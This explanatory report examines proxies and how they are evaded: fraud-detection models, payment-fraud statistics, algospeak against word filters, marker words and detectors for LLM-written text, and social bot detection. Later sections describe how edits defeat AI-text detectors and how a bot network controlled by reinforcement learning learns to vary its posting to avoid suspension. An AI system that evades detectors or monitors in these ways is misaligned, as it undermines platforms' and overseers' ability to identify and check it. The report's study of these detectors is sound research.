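Over the whole test period, GAMER raised F1 from 0.550 to 0.683 with one type of model and from 0.534 to 0.666 with another, about 24% in both cases. The paper's headline figure of 67.5% is a daily average, so it gives a lot of weight to days when the ordinary model did very badly. Of four more conventional defences, which train a model on slightly altered examples, the best raised F1 by 6% and the other three lowered it. Those methods prepare a model for small changes, but a fraudster can change an amount or an account's age by as much as the budget allows.

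The researchers also simulated attacks on the public card data from 2013, which cover too short a time to show real adaptation. As the simulated fraudster's budget grew from 100 to 500 units, the ordinary model's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.28, while GAMER's fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. But in this test GAMER was given the exact cost of falsifying each feature, which no real company knows. In a separate simulation where GAMER was given badly wrong costs, its F1 fell by an average of 6.5%.

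After the company began using GAMER, it estimated that fraudsters' costs had risen by about 20%, and daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. The paper includes no comparison with a similar company that did not use GAMER. According to regulatory data cited in the paper, attackers moved to other payment platforms, so at least some of the fraud continued elsewhere.

### Where the fraud has gone

Official figures show a similar shift away from the payments that checks cover best. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank reported €4.2 billion of payment fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. The rate was stable at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. They found that *strong customer authentication*, which makes payers prove their identity in two ways, still works against the types of fraud it was designed for. But criminals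 increasingly trick people into making payments themselves. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that card fraud grew by 4% to €1.3 billion, while fraudulent bank transfers grew by 24% to €2.5 billion.

In Britain, banks often ask online shoppers for a one-time passcode and treat knowing the code as a proxy for being the cardholder. Criminals now trick cardholders into revealing it. The consumer group Which? says such checks only "briefly deterred" card fraudsters. Purchases with stolen card details reached a record 3.2 million cases in 2025, up 13% in a year, and losses rose by 3% to £423.5 million.

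The average loss in these cases has fallen from £300 in 2016 to £132. UK Finance credits the passcodes and other security checks, while Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to avoid notice. Both explanations may be right. Card fraud has also fallen as a share of spending, from 8.4p in every £100 in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, so the defences have not collapsed.

British banks say they stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, or £1.68 billion in total. This resembles recall, the share of fraud that is caught, but its accuracy depends on knowing which blocked payments were fraudulent. If the banks had counted every blocked payment as fraud and 40% of the blocked money was from legitimate payments, the true figure would be 59p.

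In the first half of 2026, unauthorised fraud cases fell by 17% to 1.64 million, and losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from payments that victims made themselves rose by 22% to £316 million. A genuine customer makes these payments, usually from a familiar device and an established account, so most of the features that reveal a stolen card look normal without the fraudster having to falsify them.

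### Identities made with AI

In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-prevention companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn that fraudsters use deepfakes and identities invented with artificial intelligence to get past the checks for opening an account. Persona says AI-generated images are the fastest-changing type of attack on its selfie checks. None of the three companies says how many fake identities get through.

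British loss figures do not show a surge so far. Losses from card identity theft fell by 12% in 2025 to £54 million, and cases fell by 11%. FICO, which sells fraud-scoring software, takes this as a sign that banks are getting better at stopping synthetic identities (*UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics*). But Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the period, with identity fraud and account takeovers driving the rise. The database counts cases, including many outside card fraud, so card losses could fall while the number of cases rises.

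Neither figure counts AI-made identities separately. UK Finance defines card identity theft as opening or taking over an account in someone else's name, which leaves out invented people. When the identity is invented, there is no real cardholder to dispute a payment. If the account holder borrows money and disappears, the bank may record an ordinary unpaid debt and so train its fraud model to treat the application as honest.

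## Words as signs of banned or machine-written text

People can get a post past a word filter for free by writing the banned word differently, as long as readers still understand it, whereas a fraudster has to pay extra for an account with some history. Social media companies still use word lists because a computer can check every post against one almost instantly. More recently, readers and editors have begun to treat certain words as signs that a *language model*, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text, wrote or revised a document.

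### How a word filter works

To build a filter, a platform lists words or hashtags, and software checks each new post against the list. If the software finds a match, it may block the post, hide it from searches, add a warning or send it to a human moderator. The target category might be posts that encourage self-harm, and the proxy is a word that often appears in them. A simple filter ignores the rest of the post, so it treats a post urging others to starve themselves the same as a former patient's warning against it.

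Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 500 encourage self-harm (the figures are invented). A word on its filter's list appears in 300 of these and in 700 other posts, many by people asking for help or offering it. So 30% of the posts the filter flags are harmful (its precision), and it catches 60% of all harmful posts (its recall). Then four in five people in both groups switch to a new spelling. The filter now catches 60 harmful posts and 140 others, so its precision is still 30%, but its recall has dropped to 12%. Moderators who look only at flagged posts cannot tell whether there are fewer harmful posts or the filter is missing more of them.

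If the platform adds the new spelling to its list, it catches the 240 harmful posts it was missing but also flags another 560 harmless ones. If only the people posting harmful material had switched, every post with the new spelling would be harmful, and the new spelling would be a far better sign than the original word. How useful an altered word is as a sign therefore depends on who else has adopted it. Cash deposits just under $10,000 posed the same problem, because honest shopkeepers made them too.

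### Eating-disorder hashtags on Instagram

In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an exposé of blogs that promoted extreme thinness, and within months several platforms announced restrictions. Instagram stopped returning results for some hashtags linked to eating disorders and put warnings on others.

In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues used 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to study how users responded when Instagram restricted pro-eating disorder tags. Users changed the spelling of the restricted tags, and the changes became more elaborate over time. Communities that used the altered tags showed 15% to 30% more participation and support than those using the originals. Their posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the larger community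 did, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), a summary from the researchers' university, Georgia Tech.

The data can't establish the further claim in that summary's headline, that banning words "makes it worse". People with a passing interest may have given up when their searches stopped working, leaving the most committed users, or the most ill, under the new tags. The average post there would then be worse even if the ban had harmed nobody. The study does show that the restricted tags no longer led to some of the most worrying posts.

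Later, some users stopped labelling their posts at all. Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), an article in an online media journal, describes people who avoided hashtags and any other text that would link their pictures to eating disorders. A word filter catches none of these posts. But strangers find posts through hashtags, so users who drop them probably reach fewer newcomers, which a platform might count as a partial success.

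There is also evidence that moderation helps. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. Users on all three sought support in similar ways, but platforms with weaker moderation, such as Twitter/X, allowed echo chambers that amplified praise of anorexia. The sites differ in many other ways, including who uses them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moderation. It also covers moderation as a whole, not just word lists.

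Chancellor's team suggested leaving the tags searchable but first showing links to organisations that offer help, or having the search box suggest terms related to recovery. Users would have less reason to change their spelling, and showing a link to someone who did not need it would do little harm, because they could ignore it.

### Creators who change harmless words

Many people who alter their words have posted nothing that the platform bans. On TikTok this is called *algospeak*, and the best-known example is "unalive" for "kill" or "die". In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 creators who used it, from 198 they had contacted after searching TikTok for videos containing words from a list of 70 substitutes. The 19 had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and made videos about subjects such as sex education, gay and lesbian life, race, books and pole dancing.

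Most of the creators said they used substitute words because TikTok had removed or hidden harmless videos. One creator who taught viewers about sexual assault wrote out the word "harassment", and TikTok took the video down for harassment. TikTok removed another of that creator's videos after it mentioned Nazis. It also removed a sex educator's anatomical diagram while, by that educator's account, leaving up explicit material and hate speech.

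None of the creators knew exactly what the rules were. They worked out which words to avoid by trial and error or by watching others, and they reached different conclusions. One had discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others thought they needed a code word for it. Some took further precautions, such as adding a phrase they hoped would stop the software from mistaking ordinary clothing for nudity.

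The interviews show why people with nothing to hide use algospeak, but not how common such people are. The researchers excluded videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, so they were unlikely to meet many creators who used algospeak to hide banned material. They also had only the creators' own accounts of why TikTok removed a video.

In a much larger study of captions, *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) collected 200,913 Chinese videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they are usually more popular. The narrator normally says the original word while the caption shows an altered one. Zhao counted only words in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters, so the results are a lower bound. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained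 at least one such word.

| Subject of the word | Altered uses | Share of all uses altered |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Superlatives, such as "first" or "most" | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.7% |

A narrator who says that one character kills another is describing a film, so few of these captions can have been threats or incitement. The superlatives were even less likely to be violations. China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce it strictly against sellers, but only 498 of the videos, about 0.3%, contained an advertisement inserted by the creator. In nearly all the others, creators were applying a rule for advertisers to ordinary storytelling.

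Douyin's vice-president, Liang Li, told creators that the restrictions applied only to online selling and that the circulating lists of "sensitive words" were rumours. Zhao concludes that algospeak depends more on what users believe about moderation than on what platforms moderate. That is plausible, though a platform's assurance is weak evidence about its own software. Creators whose audience has suddenly shrunk may have good reason to doubt it, and they also post the same videos on sites with different rules.

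Two commercial tools that creators use to check captions before posting also flagged largely different words from those the creators altered. Zhao restored the original words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran both tools on it. Of the 171 words that creators had altered, the tools flagged 61, or 36%. They also raised about 4,000 flags on words that creators had left alone. If the alterations and the flags are both meant to match the platform's blocklist, at least one of them matches it poorly.

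In videos with advertisements, creators altered 3.0% of superlatives, which advertising law covers, compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. This suggests that a clear rule has some effect. But they altered only 2.6% of words about poison and drugs in the videos with advertisements, compared with 5.4% in the others. Zhao cannot fully explain this pattern. The captions contained hardly any altered political terms, probably because creators avoided politics.

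### How a substitute wears out

A substitute for a banned word has to be obscure enough to get past the filter and familiar enough for the audience to understand. These requirements conflict once the audience grows. A new word may start in a small community, but viewers pick it up, other creators copy it and newspapers explain it, and by then the platform's staff know it too.

The researchers who interviewed TikTok creators found their 70 substitute words in news articles and public posts. When they searched for the words on TikTok, three returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or the number of a crisis line. TikTok had evidently added those three to a list. Many of the creators had noticed this happening to their own substitutes and had switched to new ones. Douyin has published examples of altered words that it discourages.

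Each round of bans makes the list longer and catches more harmless posts (spillover), because creators who adopted the substitute to talk about sex education or film plots match the filter again. When more innocent people use a substitute, the platform learns about it sooner but gains less by banning it.

### Filters that read the context

A language model can use a whole caption to infer what an unfamiliar word probably means. Zhao's study partly tested this, because 200,000 sets of captions were too many to read by hand. Zhao gave OpenAI's GPT-4o some examples of altered words, trained it further on 20 more, and asked it to find others and infer the originals. Zhao checked every suggestion and kept 2,067 altered terms.

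GPT-4o, now several generations old, could decode substitutes in bulk, and newer models can probably do it better. But Zhao does not report how many of its suggestions were wrong, and could not estimate how many altered words it missed. Some substitutes remained ambiguous even after a person had checked them, including one that could mean either "kill a person" or "dead person".

After decoding a word, a moderator still has to decide whether the post breaks a rule. A system that restored every altered word in these captions would mostly have found people retelling thrillers. Reading the context should help with this decision too, since the mistakes that TikTok creators complained about, such as treating a video about harassment as harassment, came from ignoring context.

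If a platform made fewer such mistakes, harmless creators would have less reason to use substitutes, and those who still did would be easier to tell apart from people posting banned material. But creators would first have to notice the improvement and trust it. Douyin says it can already recognise altered words and permits many of the originals, yet creators still alter them. Reading text also doesn't help with posts that contain none, such as the unlabelled pictures on Instagram. Reading the context makes the easiest kind of evasion less effective and probably shortens the time each new substitute works, but Zhao's results give no reason to think it ends the cycle.

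### "Delve" and the arrival of ChatGPT

Language models use some words more often than people do. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for such words in 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. They projected each word's 2024 frequency from its frequency in 2021 and 2022, then compared the projection with the actual figure. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it had almost no influence on the 2021 and 2022 figures.

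"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in about 14 times as many and "showcasing" in about 11 times as many. In earlier years the words that suddenly became common were mostly about new subjects, such as Ebola, Zika or Covid, but in 2024 they were almost all matters of style. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) found a similar pattern across several databases. Use of "delve" rose by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024, while the more traditional "investigate" rose by 9%.

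For a time, "delves" was a very precise sign that a language model had revised an abstract. In 2024, the word appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as the earlier trend predicted. If language models caused the whole excess, they were used on at least 96% of the abstracts that contained it. But most abstracts that a model had revised did not contain the word, so its recall was poor.

Kobak and colleagues combined 291 of the rarer style words to catch more abstracts processed by language models. The share of abstracts with at least one of these words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. A separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "additionally", showed an excess of 13.4 points. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

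The estimate was about 5% for Britain and 20% for China and South Korea. Researchers who are not native English speakers have more use for such help. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use models just as often and be better at noticing and deleting the odd words. In that case the count would partly measure how well authors edit.

### Why "delve" declined

By the spring of 2024, several research papers had named words that ChatGPT overused. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked the monthly frequency of these words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several others began to appear less often in April 2024, just after the publicity. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to become more common.

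Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using language models but started removing the notorious words. Other researchers had attributed the drop in these words to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that the drop began too early for that. Authors can change an abstract on the day they submit it, so they could plausibly have reacted quickly to bad publicity. It makes sense that they would leave "significant" alone, since the word doesn't arouse suspicion.

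Their argument rules out GPT-4o as the cause of the first drop, but it does not rule out other changes to the models. Companies adjust their models between named releases, and their staff had presumably read about "delve" too. After May, a new model and more careful authors would have moved the word counts in the same direction, so counts from abstracts cannot separate the two effects. The two can also overlap, because an author can tell a model to avoid certain words. When Geng and Trotta told a model to avoid four of the words while revising abstracts, it used them less often but did not stop completely.

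Changes in the models better explain where new marker words come from. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the phrase "rather than" rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in language technology papers in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. They also had three OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and the generated papers used the phrase even more often.

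Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that models pick up this contrasting phrase during a stage of training in which they learn which of two answers people prefer. In the data they examined, raters tended to choose answers that contained the phrase. A single contrast can make an answer sound careful, but raters who compare short answers don't see how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper. The researchers expect that if developers corrected only this phrase, models would express the same contrast in another way. A list of marker words would then go out of date even if no author tried to hide the use of a model.

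Both causes probably matter. Authors' editing best fits the sudden fall in April 2024, and changes in training best fit the new habits that have appeared since. The new phrase is also much harder to use as evidence against anyone. Two experienced researchers, who did not know what year each text came from, judged only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and seldom agreed on which.

### What word counts still show

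The decline of "delve" did not mean that authors had stopped using language models. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from a leading human-computer interaction conference between 1982 and 2026. The well-known marker words spiked around 2024 and then faded, but the prose kept changing. On a standard reading-ease scale, where lower scores mean harder text, the typical paper's score fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026.

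Even common words can help date a paper. Kosch and colleagues trained a program to tell papers published in 2021 to 2023 from those published in 2024 to 2026 using only words such as "of", "is" and "across". Given one paper from each period, it could tell which was which about 86% of the time, compared with 58% when they repeated the test around 2014, when nothing special had happened. But some of the changes, such as longer words, began in 2021 or 2022, before researchers could have used ChatGPT to write these papers, so a count that attributed every change to language models would be too high.

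Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get more out of the marker words. Let q be the share of papers that contain a given word, and p the share that would have contained it without language models. The simple difference, q − p, understates how many papers a model has touched, because some of those papers would have contained the word anyway. A better lower bound is

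(q − p) / (1 − p).

In December 2025, for example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% predicted by the earlier trend. The formula divides this 17-point difference by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word, which gives 25%. Using a large set of words instead of one, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of full papers published that month showed signs of a language model. Their estimate for 2024 abstracts is 31%, more than twice the earlier minimum estimate of 13.5%.

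The method works only if p is right, and p comes from a line fitted to data from 2018 to 2022. Since then, some people have picked up the models' vocabulary in their own writing, which would make the estimate too high. Others avoid the words on purpose, which would make it too low. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be small compared with the effect of direct use of the models. Surveys offer some support for this. In one from mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models to help them write.

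These estimates describe large collections of papers and cannot show that a particular author used a model. For example, the word "these" is useless as evidence about a single paper, even though it is useful in a count of a million. "Delves" was once good evidence about a single abstract, but authors learned to delete it because it was conspicuous.

### AI-text detectors

Teachers and editors usually want to know whether a machine wrote a single text, and several companies and research groups offer detectors. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Others are trained on human and machine writing. In both cases the proxy is a statistical pattern spread over the whole text, which is harder to spot and remove than one word.

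Detection of machine-written text is still not very reliable. Kosch and colleagues summarise the main problems. Some detectors work best with access to the internals of the model that wrote the text, which companies often do not allow. Others tend to overfit to the models they were trained on, and simple edits can defeat them. Detectors also wrongly flag people who write non-standard varieties of English. OpenAI withdrew its detector because of low accuracy, and researchers still disagree about whether accurate detection of single texts is possible.

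Geng and Trotta ran Binoculars, a well-regarded detector, on abstracts from 2018 to 2025. The average score did not change over those years, although many authors were using language models by the end. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts, the revised versions scored much the same as the originals. This was a hard test because a person had written each text first, and it is only weak evidence of how well Binoculars detects text that a model writes from scratch. But revision is one of the most common ways researchers use these models.

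Evasion makes a detector less fair as well as less useful. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which a language model wrote 1,000 (again, the figures are invented). If the detector catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest essays, the university accuses 700 guilty students and 180 innocent ones, so about 20% of its accusations are false. If students then learn to disguise machine-written text, and the detector catches only 20% of it while still flagging 2% of the honest essays, the university accuses 200 guilty students and the same 180 innocent ones. Almost half of its accusations are now false.

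Many of the published tests of detectors are old. Those that Holzwarth and colleagues cite as evidence that detectors are inaccurate date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how well the newest detectors recognize text from the newest models. A better detector would also need a clearer definition of "AI-written". Editors care whether a language model corrected a preposition or invented a study, but the term covers everything from one to the other if nine papers in ten bear some trace of a model.

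Geng and Trotta cite 2025 research that found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can recognise its text accurately. They add that the same people would know how to remove the signs from their own work.

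## Profile features as signs of a fake account

If a social media company cannot tell from a post whether a person wrote it, it can look at the account that published it. Researchers began publishing methods for detecting *bots*, accounts that software runs, in 2010. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) explains that nearly all the early detectors evaluated one account at a time, on the assumption that every bot differed visibly from a person.

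### Why the early signs worked

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compares 1,387 people with 1,045 bots in an old collection of Twitter accounts that reviewers checked by hand. The averages show why the early features looked promising.

| Feature | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Age of account | 2,420 days | 1,429 days |
| Kept the default profile settings | 22% | 60% |
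| Accounts followed per follower | 1.5 | 14.6 |
| Posts per day | 4.8 | 25.7 |
| Verified badge | 46% | 1% |

Twitter kept deleting bots and their operators kept opening new accounts, so bot accounts tended to be newer than those of ordinary users, who stayed for years. Choosing a profile picture takes a minute, but someone with a thousand bots has to do it a thousand times, and so had a reason to skip it. Spam bots followed many strangers in the hope of being followed back, but few strangers did, so the bots followed many more accounts than followed them. Bots could also post all day and night, which helped operators whose income depended on the number of messages.

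These signs appeared because operators created accounts in bulk and spent almost nothing on each one. Cresci reports that a thousand fake followers sold for as little as $12, or just over a cent per account.

The table makes the features look more reliable than they are, though, because nearly half of the people in it had a verified badge. Twitter then gave the badge mainly to public figures, so many of these people were far better known than an ordinary user. A real newcomer with 12 followers and no picture would look much more like a bot. Posting rates also vary so widely within both groups that they are weak evidence about any one account. *Fame for sale* (2015), an earlier test on known fake followers, reports that most of the simple rules circulating in the media did poorly, while features that academics had designed to catch spam did well.

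### Bots with convincing profiles

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, studied bots that lacked most of these signs. During a mayoral election in Rome, a candidate's marketing firm used almost 1,000 bots to publicise his policies. Each bot had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers and friends, most of them real people. The bots posted a few times a day, mainly quotations, songs and videos. But whenever the candidate posted, they all reposted it within minutes. A second group of bots promoted a mobile app and a third promoted products on Amazon, and both hid their advertisements among harmless posts.

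For comparison, the researchers collected older kinds of spam bots and bought fake followers. To find genuine users, they asked random Twitter accounts a simple question and kept those whose replies clearly came from a person. They then checked which accounts Twitter had suspended after years of activity.

| Accounts | Number | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 3,474 | under 1% |
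| Bots posting scam links | 100 | 99% |
| Bought followers | 3,351 | 73% |
| Other older spam bots | 1,000 | 9% |
| Rome election bots | 994 | 5% |
| App bots | 3,457 | 4% |
| Amazon bots | 467 | 0% |

The researchers also paid 247 Twitter users to sort accounts into bots and people, with at least three participants judging each account. The majority vote was correct for 91% of the older bots and 92% of the genuine accounts, but only 24% of the newer bots. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers kept only participants who did well on test questions, and all the bots in those questions were older ones.

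BotOrNot, a public detector from Indiana University that used more than 1,000 features of each account, caught 21% of the Rome bots but 95% of the Amazon bots, so some newer bots could still be detected. A second detector, designed to catch bots that evolve, caught 17% of the Rome bots and 41% of the Amazon bots.

Comparing accounts with one another worked much better. The team's own method, *digital DNA*, writes each account's actions as a string of letters and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. It caught 97% of the Rome bots and 86% of the Amazon bots, with very few false alarms. But the test favoured this method, because the researchers had confirmed the newer bots by looking for shared behaviour. Bots that acted independently would have been missing from the test.

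The study shows that some bots could pass as people, but not that operators had improved them in response to detectors. The "newer" bots were not always newer, since on average the Amazon accounts among them dated from 2011, while the scam-link accounts that Twitter caught so easily dated from 2014. If there were both crude and careful bots all along and Twitter removed the crude ones, the remaining bots would have looked more like people even if no operator had changed anything. Cresci's later survey has a better example of adaptation, though he calls it anecdotal. A detector for the second generation of bots worked well at first, then failed on the bots that spread from 2016.

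### Real people among the flagged accounts

Botometer, originally called BotOrNot, became the most popular tool for counting bots on Twitter. It gives each account a score, and researchers choose the cut-off above which they count an account as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tracked the scores of 4,134 accounts for three months in 2019. Just under half were clear cases, either politicians or obvious bots, and the rest came from a collection that Botometer's developers had used to train it. Using a cut-off of 0.76 from an earlier study and assuming that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots, they found that Botometer's precision was 59% and its recall about 20%. When the human accounts in the test were all German politicians, precision fell to 24% and recall to about 10%.

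Even these figures may be too favorable. The 15% came from an earlier version of the same detector, and *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that nobody had checked that figure by hand. If only 3% of accounts were bots, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of about 20%.

In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on the Twitter accounts of members of the US Congress, and at the usual cut-off it flagged 47% of them as bots. A year later it flagged 0.4%, possibly because its developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of people. Gallwitz and Kreil then obtained data from a study that had counted almost 198,000 bots in discussions of vaccines. They examined 121 of these accounts and found that 116 were run by people, including several paediatricians and public health researchers.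 The other five were harmless bots, such as one that posted job advertisements.

In another sample, of 109 flagged followers of German political parties, they found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had posted only once. Others had stopped posting, or had let a game post their progress. These people had not changed their behaviour because of the detector, so this is mostly a case of a proxy that was poor from the start. The largest set of "bots" in Botometer's training data consisted of spam accounts from 2009 and 2010, and the researchers who collected them never claimed that software ran the accounts.

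Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they say they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, since the Rome bots seem to be one. They also examined only accounts that Botometer had flagged, mostly one at a time, much as the paid volunteers did when they missed three quarters of the newer bots in 2017. But their evidence is much stronger where it traces an account to a named doctor at a known hospital, and they found many such people.

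### Accounts that use language models

A bot operator can now use a language model to write fluent and varied posts, so detectors have more reason to rely on an account's history. Katyal tested this on the old Twitter accounts. Given a random bot and a random person, a detector that used only account features ranked the bot as more suspicious 97.7% of the time, compared with 83% for one that used only text. Katyal then simulated a language model by removing surplus links, hashtags and capital letters from the bots' posts. On the accounts in this test, the text detector's figure fell from 84% to 79%. The account-feature detector's figure hardly changed, which was inevitable because the simulation altered only text. The accounts also predate ChatGPT, so the test does not show how modern bot operators fill in their profiles.

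In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used more recent bots, 1,140 from a real network found in 2023 and 1,906 from a simulation. They trained the same system on different kinds of data and measured how often it was right.

| Data available to the system | Bots from 2023 | Simulated bots |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Sequence of posts, reposts and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
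| Text of posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile data included the account's creation date, biography, picture and follower counts. By this measure, these features still separate bots from people almost perfectly. Posting patterns do little better than chance for the simulated bots. A simpler detector, with fixed rules about how often an account posts and how fast it gains friends, was right only 54% and 50% of the time because it flagged nearly every account.

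The profile result is probably inflated. The 2023 bots were compared with real people from collections that researchers had assembled several years earlier, so a recent creation date could by itself identify an account as a bot. The system may have learned to tell the collections apart. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard tests often overstate performance, and recommends comparing bots with people who post just as often and testing detectors on data from a later period than their training data.

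Posting rhythm is also easier to disguise when software learns to do it. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment in which 86 active participants shared a purpose-built social network with 80 bots. The program controlling the bots was rewarded for spreading its message and penalised when a detector suspended an account, so it learned to vary when and how often they posted. Participants reported the accounts they suspected, but their reports had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only about 0.45. Combining their reports with automatic detectors worked better than either alone.

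*TeleTwin* (2026) points out that language models make it easy to avoid an old sign used in group detection, many accounts posting the same content at the same time. A bot network can now spread one message in many different wordings. Coordinated timing and shared targets may still reveal the network, since its accounts have to act together to have much effect.

### The badge that X began to sell

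A proxy can also lose its meaning when the platform changes the requirements for it. Twitter once gave its blue badge to accounts whose owners it had verified, and almost no bots in Katyal's data had one. After Elon Musk bought the company, it dropped that check and began selling the badge to subscribers. The manipulation cost became the price of a subscription, so impostors could imitate a verified user by paying.

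On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after proceedings that had begun two years earlier. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of the fine to the "verified" badge. The rest was for failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission objected that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, as reproduced in EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The law does not require platforms to verify their users, as Poland's communications regulator notes in UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), but X was at fault for suggesting that it had done so.

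### The country label

In November 2025, X began showing on each profile the country or region where the account appears to be based, which it infers from internet addresses. X also shows how often the account has changed its username. Users soon found that some accounts devoted to Donald Trump, with American flags and verified badges, had owners in South Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe, according to Associated Press' *X's New Feature Raises Questions About Foreign Origins of U.S. Political Accounts* (2025). The motive may be political influence, but Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) also mentions the share of revenue that X pays to popular accounts.

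X adjusted the feature within days. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that X added a warning for accounts that probably use a VPN, a service that can hide a user's location. X also stopped showing the country where the owner had first registered and exempted government accounts. Some early locations were wrong.

In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) measured how account owners responded. They compared 4,100 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States but that X placed elsewhere with 4,100 whose claim was consistent with where X placed them. They had recorded the claims before the launch, so accounts stayed in the study even if their owners later edited their profiles. Over the 14 weeks after the launch, the first group posted 13.1% less than expected from the trend in the second.

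The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with no clear change in Europe. Someone in Europe who claims an American location may well have moved between the two, so this suggests that deliberate impostors account for most of the decline. Before the launch, the mismatched accounts posted more scams and more about cryptocurrency than the others but did not lean further left or right, so many were probably after money. They were also about 10 percentage points less likely to have a blue badge, so even a paid badge may be weak evidence of honesty about location.

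Readers hardly reacted to the country labels. X said people had used the feature more than 360 million times, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025), but the average number of replies and reposts per post did not change. The country appears on the profile page rather than beside each post, so many readers may never have seen it.

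The study cannot show how many impostors evaded the feature. An account in Asia that hid its location and appeared to be American would have counted as honest. Owners who posted less may have opened new accounts or moved to another site. X had suspended 3.0% of the mismatched accounts by the end, compared with 0.3% of the others, though Chuai and colleagues think this is too few to affect the result much.

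The feature also harms honest users. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that it exposes people to privacy violations and to governments that pursue their critics abroad. A dissident who uses a VPN for protection may get the same profile warning as a scammer. Chuai and colleagues recommend treating a mismatch as one piece of context, not as grounds for punishment. Huo (2025) reports that the researcher Darren Linvill used a mismatch this way. He and his colleagues had long suspected that Iran's government controlled certain accounts posing as British supporters or opponents of Scottish independence, and X's data now connected one of the accounts to an Iranian version of the app.

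### What makes a feature hard to imitate

A profile feature remains a reliable sign of a fake account only if imitating it costs more than the account will earn. A seller who gets a cent for each fake follower cannot spend a dollar on an older account, so account age should remain a useful sign of fake followers. A scammer who expects $500 from a victim can easily afford an older account, since six months of account history cost fraudsters only about $21 in the payment data.

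Features are more reliable signs of a fake account when operators cannot change them without making their bots less useful. The Rome bots could have good photos and biographies, but they had to repost the candidate's messages quickly to make the messages look popular. Cresci and colleagues argue that a large enough group with a common goal will leave traces however convincing each member is. The argument is weaker for small or loosely coordinated groups, and Cresci warns that enthusiastic people who act together can look like bots.

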